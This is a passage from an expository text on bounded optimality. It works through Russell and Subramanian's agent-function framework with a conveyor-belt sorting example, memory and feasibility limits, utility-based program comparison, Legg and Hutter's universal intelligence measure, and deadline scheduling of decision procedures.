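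The internal state doesn't have to contain everything useful about the past either. Sinha and Mahajan reserve the term "information state" for an agent state that is sufficient to predict both the expected reward of each action and its own next value. An agent loses nothing by basing its decisions on an information state alone. The rough reader's internal state is not an information state. On M, it is (3, verdict 0) at t = 2 after either a clean 0 or a smudged 1, but a push to the left earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Definition 4 still gives the rough reader an agent function, though not a very good one.

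### The functions of the belt programs

On both M and 2M, each of the three programs reads the tag at t = 0 or not at all. We can therefore write out its whole agent function by giving the step at which it pushes and the direction for each possible first percept:

| Program and machine | Pushes at | First percept 0 | First percept 1 | First percept s | First percept – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess left on M or 2M | t = 0 | left | left | left | left |
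| Rough reader on M | t = 2 | left | right | left | null |
| Rough reader on 2M | t = 1 | left | right | left | null |
| Careful reader on M | t = 3 | left | right | right | null |
| Careful reader on 2M | t = 1 | left | right | right | null |

The action is null at all other steps. The careful reader on 2M implements the agent function traced through Eₛ in the first section, where nothing that could produce the function was described.

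On M, the rough reader pushes at t = 2, when the percept is –, but the push is a response to the percept at t = 0. Russell and Subramanian warn that the action following a percept need not be a response to it, because an agent that deliberates may be reacting to something much earlier. An observer who pairs each action with the percept at the same step would see – paired with null at t = 1 and with a push at t = 2, and might conclude that the agent is erratic. To find out which percepts an action depends on, we have to change one percept at a time, from more than one starting prefix, and see whether the action changes. For example, an alarm that sounds if either of two percepts was a 1 depends on both, but if both were 1, changing only one of them makes no difference.

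One exercise in aimacode, an online collection that accompanies Russell and Norvig's textbook, is to determine whether doubling a machine's speed changes the agent function of a fixed program. The table shows that it does for the rough reader but not for guess left. A higher speed can also change which percept a program reads. On M, the program "clean, store, judge, push" spends step 0 on "clean", so "store" runs at t = 1, when the tag is out of view, and the program never pushes an item. On 2M, "clean" and "store" both run at t = 0, and the program pushes at t = 1 in the same direction as the rough reader.

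On 2M, then, this program and the rough reader are different programs with the same agent function, although their functions on M differ. Programs commonly share an agent function. On M, 84 programs, including guess left, have the same one, and all of them push left first and then do nothing that leads to another push. The program "left, store, judge, push" has a different agent function, although it behaves exactly like the others on the belt because no tag is in view when it looks. In an environment that showed a tag at t = 1, it would push again at t = 3.

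### Feasible and computable functions

Every program has exactly one agent function on a given machine, but many agent functions have no program. Russell and Subramanian write Feasible(M) for the set of those that do:

Feasible(M) = { f | there is a program l in L_M with f = Agent(l, M) }

For the belt machine, the 1,554 programs on M implement only 96 different agent functions. In 81 of them, the percepts make no difference. The agent pushes left, pushes right or does nothing at each of the first four steps, which gives 3⁴ = 81 patterns. The other 15 include a push based on a verdict. The first such push comes at t = 2 in four of them and at t = 3 in the other eleven. By contrast, four percepts and three actions allow 3^340 agent functions over the same four steps, a number with more than 160 digits.

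A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, but an agent function is feasible only if some program produces every action at the right step. The careful reader's function on 2M is easy to compute but is not in Feasible(M), because it requires a push at t = 1 that depends on the tag. On M, any such push takes at least three instructions ("store", "judge" and "push"), so it can't come before t = 2.

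Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess under tournament rules. A program on a personal computer could in principle search every line of play to the end and choose the optimal minimax move, which guarantees the best result whatever the opponent does. But its agent function consists almost entirely of null actions and does not respond to percepts such as the fall of its own flag, which signals a loss on time. They claim that no possible program maximises its expected points from every position within the time allowed. The agent function that does so is computable, because chess is finite, but not feasible.

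On the belt, a faster machine does not keep all the feasible functions of a slower one. On M, the rough reader waits through steps 0 and 1 and pushes at t = 2. No program on 2M can do the same, because a program has at most four instructions, and 2M runs all four by the end of t = 1 unless a push ends a step early. A machine with a "wait" instruction, or with room for longer programs, wouldn't have this limitation. The loss does no harm here because waiting earns no reward, but it would matter if a gate opened only at t = 2.

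### More functions than programs

A machine's memory also limits which agent functions it can implement, even if it is fast enough. An agent with two percepts and two actions that runs for ten steps has 2 possible percept prefixes of length one, 4 of length two, and so on up to 1,024 of length ten, or 2,046 in all. An agent function assigns one of the two actions to each prefix, so there are 2^2046 agent functions. A machine with 1,000 bits for its program can hold at most 2^1000 different programs, and each implements one function. At most one agent function in 2^1046 is therefore feasible on this machine.

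The argument uses only the number of programs, so it holds regardless of the machine's speed or how efficiently its language encodes programs. A machine with at least 2,046 bits of program could avoid this limit. An eleventh step would raise the requirement to 4,094 bits, and each further step roughly doubles it. Putting extra information in the initial internal state, i₀, doesn't help, because i₀ depends on the program. If the designer may choose the contents of memory separately, those bits count as part of the program.

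We can't tell from the count whether any function that somebody wants lacks a program. Most of the 2^2046 functions have no pattern, and nobody would try to build them. The number also covers every possible environment at once. In a single deterministic environment, a given agent function produces only one history, so ten bits are enough to record its ten actions there. The shortage of programs matters when an agent has to respond differently to a great many percept histories and no short rule covers the differences.

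### How much memory a function needs

A program can be fast enough and short enough and still fail for lack of memory. To find how much memory an agent function f needs, let w be the percepts so far, possibly none, and let f_w be the function that maps any further percepts v to the action f(wv), where wv is w followed by v. Two pasts w and w′ require the same future behaviour if f_w and f_w′ are the same function. The number of different functions f_w, counted over all pasts w, is the smallest number of internal states with which any machine can implement f.

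A program with fewer states cannot implement the same agent function. If a program is in the same internal state after w and after w′, then by the induction above, started from that state, it will behave identically from then on, so f_w and f_w′ must be equal. The program must therefore be in different internal states after w and w′ whenever f_w and f_w′ differ.

That many states are also enough. We can use the functions f_w as the internal states and start in f. In state f_w, on percept o, the machine outputs f_w(o) and moves to f_wo. According to *Well-Pointed Coalgebras*, which credits Eilenberg, this smallest machine is finite exactly when there are finitely many functions f_w, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) builds minimal Mealy machines the same way, starting from the function and repeatedly working out the function that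 remains after one more input.

Take an agent with percepts a and b that must repeat its first percept for ever. It needs three internal states:

| Internal state | On percept a | On percept b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Output a, go to "always a" | Output b, go to "always b" |
| Always a | Output a, stay | Output a, stay |
| Always b | Output b, stay | Output b, stay |

The start state can't be merged with either of the others, because its output still depends on the percept. The machine doesn't need to store the first percept before responding to it, since M receives the current percept as an argument. Kutay and colleagues also don't count the current observation towards the memory limit. But they let the controller's rules change from one step to the next, whereas M has no access to the time, so an agent built to Definition 3 has to use internal states to count steps.

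On the belt, such waiting requires more memory. The careful reader's function needs four internal states on 2M: the start, "push left next", "push right next" and "finished". On M it needs eight, because the agent has to remember the direction for two more steps and track how many of those steps are left. For the rough reader on M, the test gives six states, as did merging states in the previous section.

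Suppose an agent must answer at every step whether it has received more 1s than 0s so far. Its answers depend only on the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, and each value of this difference requires its own internal state. If two percept histories have different values, the same further percepts can bring the smaller value to exactly 0 while the larger stays positive. The correct answer is then "no" for one history and "yes" for the other, so the two histories must lead to different states. Since the difference can be any whole number, no finite set of internal states is enough.

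If the agent's memory is fixed, we can also work out how many percepts are enough to make it fail. Suppose it has 30 internal states, as many as the belt machine. After 30 percepts, the difference can have 31 values, so two percept sequences with different values lead to the same internal state. At most 30 further percepts bring the smaller difference to 0, and the agent then gives the same answer in both cases although the correct answers differ. Some sequence of at most 60 percepts therefore makes it fail. This limit rises quickly as memory grows. A 64-bit signed counter receiving a billion percepts a second would take about 292 years to overflow, even if every percept were a 1. For most purposes, an agent with that counter is as good as one with unlimited memory, though their agent functions differ.

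An agent with too little memory to be right every time can still be right some of the time. In an example from Kutay and colleagues, an agent has to name the position of a target that moves around a ring of K places. At each step, a sensor reports either the position itself or only the target's latest move. An agent with K memory states can always work out the position. If the sensor is always reliable and 2^B divides K, the best possible agent with B bits of memory is right, on average, in a fraction 2^B/K of the steps where it learns only the move. With eight places, three bits are enough to be right every time, while two bits are enough to be right in half of those steps on average. The agent with two bits has to treat some different pasts alike, which is also the difficulty in the absent-minded driver problem discussed later.

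### Finite agents in finite environments

If both I and X are finite, an agent and a deterministic environment must eventually repeat themselves. There are N = |X| × |I| possible pairs (X(t), I(t)). Steps 0 to N contain N + 1 pairs, so the pairs at some two steps i and j, with i < j, must be the same. Each pair determines the next, so the pairs at i + 1 and j + 1 are also the same, and so on. From step i onwards, the whole system, including its percepts and actions, repeats every j − i steps.

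On the belt, N is 18 × 30 = 540, but the repetition starts much sooner. With the rough reader on M in Eₛ, the item is in the left bin and the program has ended by t = 3, and the pair never changes again. A thermostat gives a longer cycle. Suppose it turns the heater on whenever the room is below 19 degrees, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. Once the room reaches 18 degrees, it alternates between 18 and 19 for ever.

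A state history is infinite, but a modeller can stop the simulation as soon as a pair repeats, because the same cycle then continues forever. A repeated percept is not enough, since the internal state may have changed.

A finite agent in such an environment also can't carry out some tasks by itself. For example, it can't press a button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever, because the gaps keep growing while its cycle has a fixed length. It can't keep learning indefinitely either, because after one full cycle it returns to an earlier internal state. It may run for a very long time before reaching these limits, though. With steps of a tenth of a second, a 30-bit counter runs for about three years before it repeats, and a 64-bit counter for more than 50 billion years.

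The result requires the environment, as well as the agent, to be finite. A finite agent that copies each percept to its output will never settle into a cycle if the environment supplies the digits of π one after another. But that environment needs infinitely many states, since a finite one would eventually start repeating its digits. An environment that stores all its random outcomes in its initial state also needs infinitely many states if it is to provide fresh outcomes for ever.

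If f_e draws the outcomes as it goes, X can stay finite, but a pair no longer determines the next one. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) notes that a finite controller and a finite environment then form a Markov chain with finitely many states. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a set of pairs that it never leaves, and it returns to each of them again and again, though not necessarily in a fixed order.

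## Assigning value to a program and comparing programs

Nothing in the definitions of agents and environments makes it better to push an item into its bin than to let it run off the belt. Russell and Subramanian supply this with the utility function, which assigns a real number to every state history:

U : state histories → ℝ

An agent function f in an environment E produces exactly one state history, effects(f, E), so we can score the function by scoring the history:

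V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

A program l on a machine M implements exactly one agent function, so it gets that function's value:

V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

A designer seldom knows which environment the agent will face. If 𝓔 is the set of possible environments and p(E) the probability of each, the value of the program is its average utility:

V(l, M, 𝓔) = Σ p(E) V(l, M, E), summed over all E in 𝓔

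The value of an agent function over 𝓔, V(f, 𝓔), is the same sum with V(f, E) in place of V(l, M, E). If 𝓔 is infinite, the sum may have no finite value. For example, suppose the nth environment has probability 1/2^n and a program's value there is 2^n. Each environment then adds 1 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. Bounding U prevents this.

### The values of the belt programs

On the belt, U is 1 if the item ends in the correct bin and 0 otherwise. The three environments have probabilities 0.6 (a 0), 0.3 (a clear 1) and 0.1 (a smudged 1), which gives these values:

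| Program | Machine | Utility in E₀ | Utility in E₁ | Utility in Eₛ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess left | M or 2M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rough reader | M or 2M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Careful reader | M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful reader | 2M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The careful reader is the worst of the three programs on M and the best on 2M, so we can't say which of the two readers is better until we know the machine. We also can't say how much a faster processor is worth until we know the program. Doubling the speed raises the careful reader's value by 1, but a plant with the slow processor would already run the rough reader, so it gains only 0.1 by upgrading and switching programs.

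The same question comes up when people test current AI systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's scores on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, which it played through a harness, the software connecting it to the games. With reasoning effort set to "max", the model scored 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the notes the model kept, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With hidden reasoning preserved and effort set to "high", it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize doesn't use Russell and Subramanian's framework, but under it the scores with and without preserved reasoning are the values of two different model-and-harness pairs, not two estimates of a single value for the model.

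We can compute the sum exactly for three environments. When there are many more, a designer has to draw a sample from p and average the results, and a small sample can easily miss a difference. On 2M, the two readers differ only on smudged items, and a random sample of 20 items has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including no smudged ones, in which case the readers tie. Testing both readers on smudged items alone and multiplying the difference by 0.1 takes fewer tests.

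### Why the utility function belongs to the designer

Russell and Subramanian treat U as external to both the agent and its environment. U defines the problem the designer has to solve. An agent may contain an explicit representation of U, but it doesn't have to. For example, Guess left is a single instruction with no representation of bins, tags or success, yet it has a value of 0.6.

If we scored each program by its own utility function, we couldn't compare the programs. A program that does nothing would get a perfect score if its own function gave 1 to every history.

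U also takes states as its argument, not percepts. After t = 0 the camera on the belt detects no tag, so the program receives no percept showing whether the item reached the correct bin, but the designer can still find out by looking in the bins. Covering its own camera doesn't raise an agent's score unless the designer has chosen a U that assigns higher value to states in which the camera is covered.

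### What thinking costs

U doesn't depend on the internal state or on the number of instructions the machine has run. A program can therefore compute for any length of time without losing value, provided that nothing important changes in the environment meanwhile. The careful reader gets 0 on M because the item runs off the belt, and its four instructions carry no penalty of their own. The rough reader has the same value on M and 2M, although it pushes at t = 2 on M and at t = 1 on 2M. An essay on bounded optimality published by Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where deciding to pull the pedestrian away is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

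A designer who cares about the delay itself can include it in U, since the state history shows how long the item stayed on the belt. Russell and Subramanian speak of a fixed time cost c when taking the same action one step later always lowers utility by c. Their examples include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting. They add that this can only be an approximation, because utility has a finite range, so the cost can't accumulate forever. Suppose each step of delay on the belt lowers utility by c. On M, guess left still has a value of 0.6, while the rough reader's value falls to 0.9 − 2c, so guessing is better when c is above 0.15. On 2M, the rough reader waits only one step, so guessing is better only when c is above 0.3.

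Energy and wear need more care, because a program can use them up without any delay. If the processor draws the same power at every step, f_e can drain a battery by a fixed amount per step and ignore any push once the battery is empty. But suppose that "clean" draws ten times as much power as "judge". Both give the action null, and f_e receives only the action and the environment's state, so it can't charge more for one than for the other. The modeller has to split null into a low-power and a high-power action, which makes the power draw an output of M. Two programs that used to share an agent function may then have different ones, and different values. (An environment that reacts to the program's text, and not just to its actions, needs a larger change, which a later section describes.)

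### When the ranking flips

Let the probabilities of the three environments be p₀, p₁ and pₛ. On either machine, guess left has a value of p₀ and the rough reader has a value of p₀ + p₁. The rough reader does at least as well as guess left with each kind of item, so its value is at least as high whatever the probabilities are. For the same reason, no program has a higher value than the careful reader on 2M, which has a value of 1.

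A change in the probabilities can reverse the ranking of two programs only if each gets some items right that the other gets wrong. The program "guess right", whose only instruction is "right", has a value of p₁ + pₛ, or 0.4 with the original probabilities. Its value is higher than guess left's when fewer than half of the items are 0s, and higher than the rough reader's when smudged 1s are more common than 0s. Suppose a worn printer smudges most of the 1s, so that the probabilities are 0.3 for 0s, 0.2 for clear 1s and 0.5 for smudged 1s. Guess right, which ignores the tag, then has a value of 0.7 on M, while the rough reader, which reads it, has 0.5 and guess left has 0.3.

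A change in U can have the same effect as a change in p because the value formula multiplies them. With the original probabilities, guess right also beats the rough reader if sorting a smudged item is worth more than six times as much as sorting any other item.

If mistakes are penalized, the careful reader can have a higher value than the rough reader on M. Suppose an item in the wrong bin has a utility of −w, while a lost item still has a utility of 0. The careful reader never delivers anything on M, so its value is 0. The rough reader's value is 0.9 − 0.1w, which is negative if w is above 9. A plant that sorts medicines might have such a utility function, since it could be better off delivering nothing than misdirecting a tenth of the items.

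### Four standards of rationality

These comparisons rank programs, but they don't tell a designer what to aim for. Russell and Subramanian discuss four properties that a theory of artificial intelligence could require of its agents. With the original probabilities and utilities, they apply to the belt with machine M like this:

| Standard | Requirement | On M |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every step, given the percepts so far | No program meets it |
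| Calculative rationality | Eventually output the action that was best when deliberation began | The careful reader meets it, with a value of 0 |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of computation and action for each decision | Value 1, if choosing the computation takes no time |
| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | The rough reader meets it, with a value of 0.9 |

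Perfect rationality, the standard of decision theory, means maximising expected utility. It doesn't require omniscience, because expected utility depends on the information the agent has. If the camera gave the same image for a 0 and a smudged 1, a perfectly rational agent would push both to the left and earn 0.9. But the standard doesn't account for the time it takes to choose an action, and Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agents exist outside trivial environments.

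According to Russell and Subramanian, AI research had mostly studied calculative rationality. A chess program can meet this standard by choosing the right move, even if it takes 10^50 times too long. Researchers would design such a program and then look for shortcuts and approximations to bring it closer to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspect that this is often a bad place to start if the goal is the best program for a given machine, though they call this belief unproven. The problem is mild in the belt example, where a shortcut is enough because deleting "clean" from the careful reader turns it into the rough reader, the best program on M. A shortcut would not be enough if the best program worked in an entirely different way.

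In 1971, I. J. Good described metalevel rationality, which he called type II rationality, as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian picture it as an object-level machine, which carries out computations that end in an action, and a metalevel machine, which chooses which computations to run. On the belt, the best computation for a 0 is the single instruction "left", and for a 1 it is "right", since both are correct and immediate. A metalevel that chose between them in no time would sort every item, even on M. But to choose, it has to know whether the tag is a 0 or a 1, which is the problem the object level was supposed to solve. Russell and Subramanian note that the metalevel problem is often the harder of the two. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, have still been useful in practice.

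Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer makes the choice once, before the agent runs. The designer compares whole programs, each of which has to deal with every environment in 𝓔, and any time a program spends deciding how to think counts as running time. If 𝓔 contained only one situation with one decision, the two standards would coincide. For a belt that carried only clear 1s, the choice under both would be "right".

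The name "bounded optimality" resembles Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", but Simon mostly studied agents that deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian say that his work described real decision-makers but didn't produce a general account of how a limited agent ought to be designed. They also define a weaker version of bounded optimality, called asymptotic bounded optimality, which the next section covers.

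### Definitions 5 and 6

In the notation of the framework, a perfectly rational agent for a set 𝓔 of environments has an agent function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, 𝓔)

and a bounded-optimal agent with architecture M has a program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, 𝓔), over all l in L_M.

These are Definitions 5 and 6 of the 1995 paper, and "argmax" means whatever gives the expression its highest value. In Definition 5, M doesn't appear, and the maximum is over all agent functions, feasible or not. In Definition 6, the maximum is over the programs that M can run. The informal account of perfect rationality takes expectations according to the agent's own beliefs, while the definitions here use the designer's p.

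On the belt, the highest possible value is 1. Of the 19,683 ways to assign actions to the nine prefixes that the belt can produce, 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 reach this value by putting every item into the correct bin. These assignments differ in when the agent pushes and what it does afterward. Definition 5 also does not restrict what the agent does on prefixes that no environment in 𝓔 can produce.

None of these 2,197 agent functions is feasible on M. Each requires a tag-dependent push by t = 2, and M can produce one only by running "store, judge, push", which sends smudged 1s to the left. Every program on M therefore fails in at least one environment. The highest value possible on M is 0.9, which a program gets by failing only in the rarest environment, as the rough reader does. Six other programs also achieve 0.9. Each consists of the rough reader's three instructions and a fourth that runs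 at t = 3, when the item is already in a bin. On 2M, the careful reader is the only program with a value of 1, and it implements one of the 2,197 agent functions, so the two definitions agree there.

They can be expected to agree whenever computing is fast compared with changes in the environment. Russell and Subramanian point out that optimal control theory, which is used to design controllers for machines and industrial plants, assumes this. It treats the controller as an essentially instantaneous implementation of the optimal agent function.

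Another advantage of Definition 6 is that a best program exists whenever every program has a value, because L_M is finite. There are infinitely many agent functions, so there may be no best one. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at time t earns t/(t + 1), while never pressing it earns 0. Pressing one step later always earns more, so for any f, another function does better, and f_opt doesn't exist. On any given machine, some program waits longest before pressing, and that program is bounded-optimal.

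Russell and Subramanian illustrate the two definitions with tournament chess on a personal computer, where f_opt isn't feasible. But at least one of the 2^(2^26) programs that fit into the computer's 8 megabytes must have the best expected score against a given population of human grandmasters. Any program with that score is a candidate for l_opt, so some program is certain to meet the definition. Russell and Subramanian don't identify one, and nobody can find one by trying every program, since the number of programs has about 20 million digits.

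A bounded-optimal program can be wrong in predictable ways. Anyone who reads the rough reader's code can tell that it will misdirect every smudged 1, but correcting this on M would lose more items than it saves. Russell and Subramanian compare their standard with Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, and agree with his conclusion that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

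### Where the probabilities come from

Both definitions take p as given. On the belt, the designer can estimate p by counting items, and the arithmetic above shows how accurate the count has to be. The rough reader's lead over guess right is p₀ − pₛ, which is 0.5 with the original figures. A quarter of all items would have to change from 0s to smudged 1s to close that lead, so the designer would still choose the same program even if the estimate were quite far off.

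Leaving out an environment is more dangerous than getting its probability slightly wrong. If the plant's records happen to contain no smudged items, the designer may set the probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A mistake in an environment with probability 0 doesn't lower a program's value, however bad the outcome, so the rough reader then has a value of 1 on both machines and is perfectly rational by Definition 5.

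Someone who doesn't trust any p can score a program by its worst case, its lowest utility in any environment of 𝓔. On 2M, this score picks out the careful reader, which is right everywhere. On M, every program fails with some kind of item, so all 1,554 score 0 and the worst case doesn't distinguish between them.

Randomising can raise the guaranteed chance of success. Suppose the plant tosses a coin for each item and runs the rough reader on heads and guess right on tails. A clear 1 is then certain to reach its bin, and a 0 or a smudged 1 has an even chance, so the guaranteed chance of success is one half. No other mixture on M does better, because no program on M can sort both 0s and smudged 1s. However, the average value falls from 0.9 to 0.65. A coin toss never helps a designer who is maximising an average, since the average of two values can't be higher than the larger one.

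The worst case is useless for comparing agents if 𝓔 is broad enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider the set of all computable environments. It contains one they call "hell", in which the reward is 0 forever whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst case.

Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one agent does better somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. One can then build an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives the highest reward forever to the agent that was behind, and nothing to the other. Comparisons that don't need p, like that between the rough reader and guess left, are therefore impossible across the whole set, and ranking one agent above another requires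 some weighting of environments.

### Weighting environments by their simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose such a weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They want to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they take the range to be all computable environments. Each environment sends the agent a reward as part of its percepts, and the total reward can't exceed 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

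Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm. Every additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose description is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

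There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and they regard preferring the simplest explanation as part of intelligence. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Under their weighting, an agent that bets on the polynomial does worse on average, as they intend.

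The choice of weights greatly affects the value of specialised agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very high value if p gave all its weight to chess. Its universal intelligence is very low, because chess has a small weight in that measure and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learner that records which actions led to reward after each observation has higher universal intelligence, because it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments. Both rankings are reasonable, since a tournament organiser and a theorist of general intelligence care about different environments.

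In terms of the 1995 framework, Υ is the value of an agent function, with 2^(−K(μ)) serving as p(E). The formula doesn't include a machine. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits while the agent thinks, and a slow program isn't penalized. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history before each action, which no program can do. The measure therefore corresponds to perfect rationality rather than bounded optimality. One could use the same weights in Definition 6 to define the best program for a given machine, but K isn't computable either, so a designer could only approximate them. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges this, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating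 real agents directly.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections. One is that the simplest environments almost completely determine the score. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but together they contribute very little to it. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because under any probability distribution over an infinite list of environments, some finite part of the list holds 99% of the weight. One can still dispute whether the simplest environments should be that part.

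The more serious objection is that the score depends on the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They take the AIXI defined by one reference machine and construct an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the highest reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that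 for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, a reference machine can be chosen that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program would still leave someone to choose the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter point out.

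So a designer who uses this measure still has to choose a distribution, and does so by choosing a machine. This is a weakness in a measure intended as an objective scale of intelligence. It matters less to a designer who is comparing programs for a known task, because the designer can measure how often each environment occurs in that task.

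## Finding the best program and proving it best

Definition 6 gives no method for finding the best program, and trying every program is practical only on a machine as small as the belt's. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where the problem can be solved completely. To do this, Russell and Subramanian specify the environment and the utility function, specify a class of machines, propose a method for constructing programs, and prove that the method always constructs a bounded-optimal one.

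### The mail sorter as an optimisation problem

Russell and Subramanian divide the mail sorter's work into episodes. An episode starts when a letter arrives and ends when the machine routes or rejects it. The environment then resets to a random state from a fixed distribution, and the utility of a whole history is the sum of the utilities of its episodes. Since one letter has no effect on the next, a designer can look for the program with the highest expected utility per letter.

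A program is a sequence of decision procedures, such as neural networks. When the machine receives the signal that the next letter is arriving, it acts on the best recommendation so far. If it completes the sequence before the signal comes, it acts at once. After each action it returns to its initial internal state. Only two properties of a procedure matter. Its quality q is the expected utility of acting on its recommendation at the very start of the episode, and its run time t is how long it takes to reach that recommendation.

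Russell and Subramanian use three procedures as an example: r₁ = (0.2, 2 s), r₂ = (0.5, 5 s) and r₃ = (0.7, 7 s). They solve the problem for a known deadline, a fixed penalty per unit of time, and a random deadline. Other researchers had already studied similar cases. In *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz traces the concept to his 1987 paper and lists another of his papers, from 1988, on urgent decisions, deadlines and uncertain deadlines.

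### Known deadlines and fixed time costs

If the deadline is known, the machine's action is as good as the best procedure it has completed by then. Running anything else first only uses up time. The best program is therefore the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish by the deadline (Theorem 1). With a deadline of 6 seconds, that procedure is r₂, and with 7 seconds or more it is r₃.

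Russell and Subramanian define a deadline mainly through the utility function, rather than as part of the environment. A given action earns the same utility at any time up to the deadline, and actions after it make no difference. They contrast this with a starter's pistol, which also marks a moment but puts different constraints on the utility of acting before and after it.

With a fixed time cost of c per second, a program's value is the quality of its best procedure minus c times its total running time. Again, a second procedure only adds to the time cost, so the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct (Theorem 2). If c is 0.05, the three procedures have values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so r₃ is best. Each procedure's quality happens to be 0.1 times its running time in seconds, so all three have a value of 0 at c = 0.1, and none is worth running at any higher c.

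### A random deadline

A sequence of several procedures becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline comes by time t. Let Cᵢ be the time at which the i-th procedure in the sequence finishes, and Qᵢ the highest quality among the first i procedures. If the deadline falls between Cᵢ and Cᵢ₊₁, the machine acts with quality Qᵢ. Multiplying each quality by the probability of that interval gives the value of a sequence s of m procedures:

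V(s) = Σ [P(Cᵢ₊₁) − P(Cᵢ)] Qᵢ, summed over i = 1 to m,

where P(Cₘ₊₁) counts as 1, because nothing is left to interrupt after the last procedure. A deadline before C₁ earns 0.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. The sequence r₁r₂r₃ finishes its procedures at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.25.

To find the best sequence, we can ignore any in which a procedure follows a better one. The machine never uses the weaker recommendation, and deleting that procedure lets the later ones finish sooner. Only sequences in increasing order of quality remain, and with three procedures there are seven:

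| Sequence | Procedures finish at (s) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₂r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four sequences tie for first place. Adding r₃ to r₂ or to r₁r₂ changes nothing, because r₃ can't finish before the last possible deadline. The tie between r₂ and r₁r₂ is a coincidence. Running r₁ first raises the quality from 0 to 0.2 for deadlines between 2 and 5 seconds, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 for deadlines between 5 and 7 seconds. The gain (3 × 0.2) equals the loss (2 × 0.3).

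Small changes to the task break this tie. If rejecting a letter is worth 0.1 and the machine rejects whenever it has no recommendation, r₂ rises to 0.30 and r₁r₂ only to 0.27, since r₂ leaves the machine without a recommendation for longer. If an unread letter instead carries a penalty of 0.1, r₁r₂ is better, at 0.23 against 0.20. Removing the signal also breaks the tie, because the machine then has to act at the end of its sequence, when the deadline may have passed. This doesn't affect single procedures, so r₂ is still worth 0.25, but r₁r₂ now acts at 7 seconds and is worth only 0.15. Russell and Subramanian don't analyze the case without a signal.

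### Constructing the best sequence

With n procedures there are 2ⁿ sequences in increasing order of quality, counting the empty one. For 40 procedures that is about 1.1 trillion. Dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, avoids comparing them all. For a sequence in increasing order of quality, we can rewrite the value as

V(s) = Σ (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁) [1 − P(Cᵢ)], with q₀ = 0.

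Each procedure adds its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time. To work out this addition, we need to know only which procedure came before it and when it finishes. The algorithm therefore fills in a table whose entry S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t:

S(i, t) = max over k < i of { S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) [1 − P(t)] }

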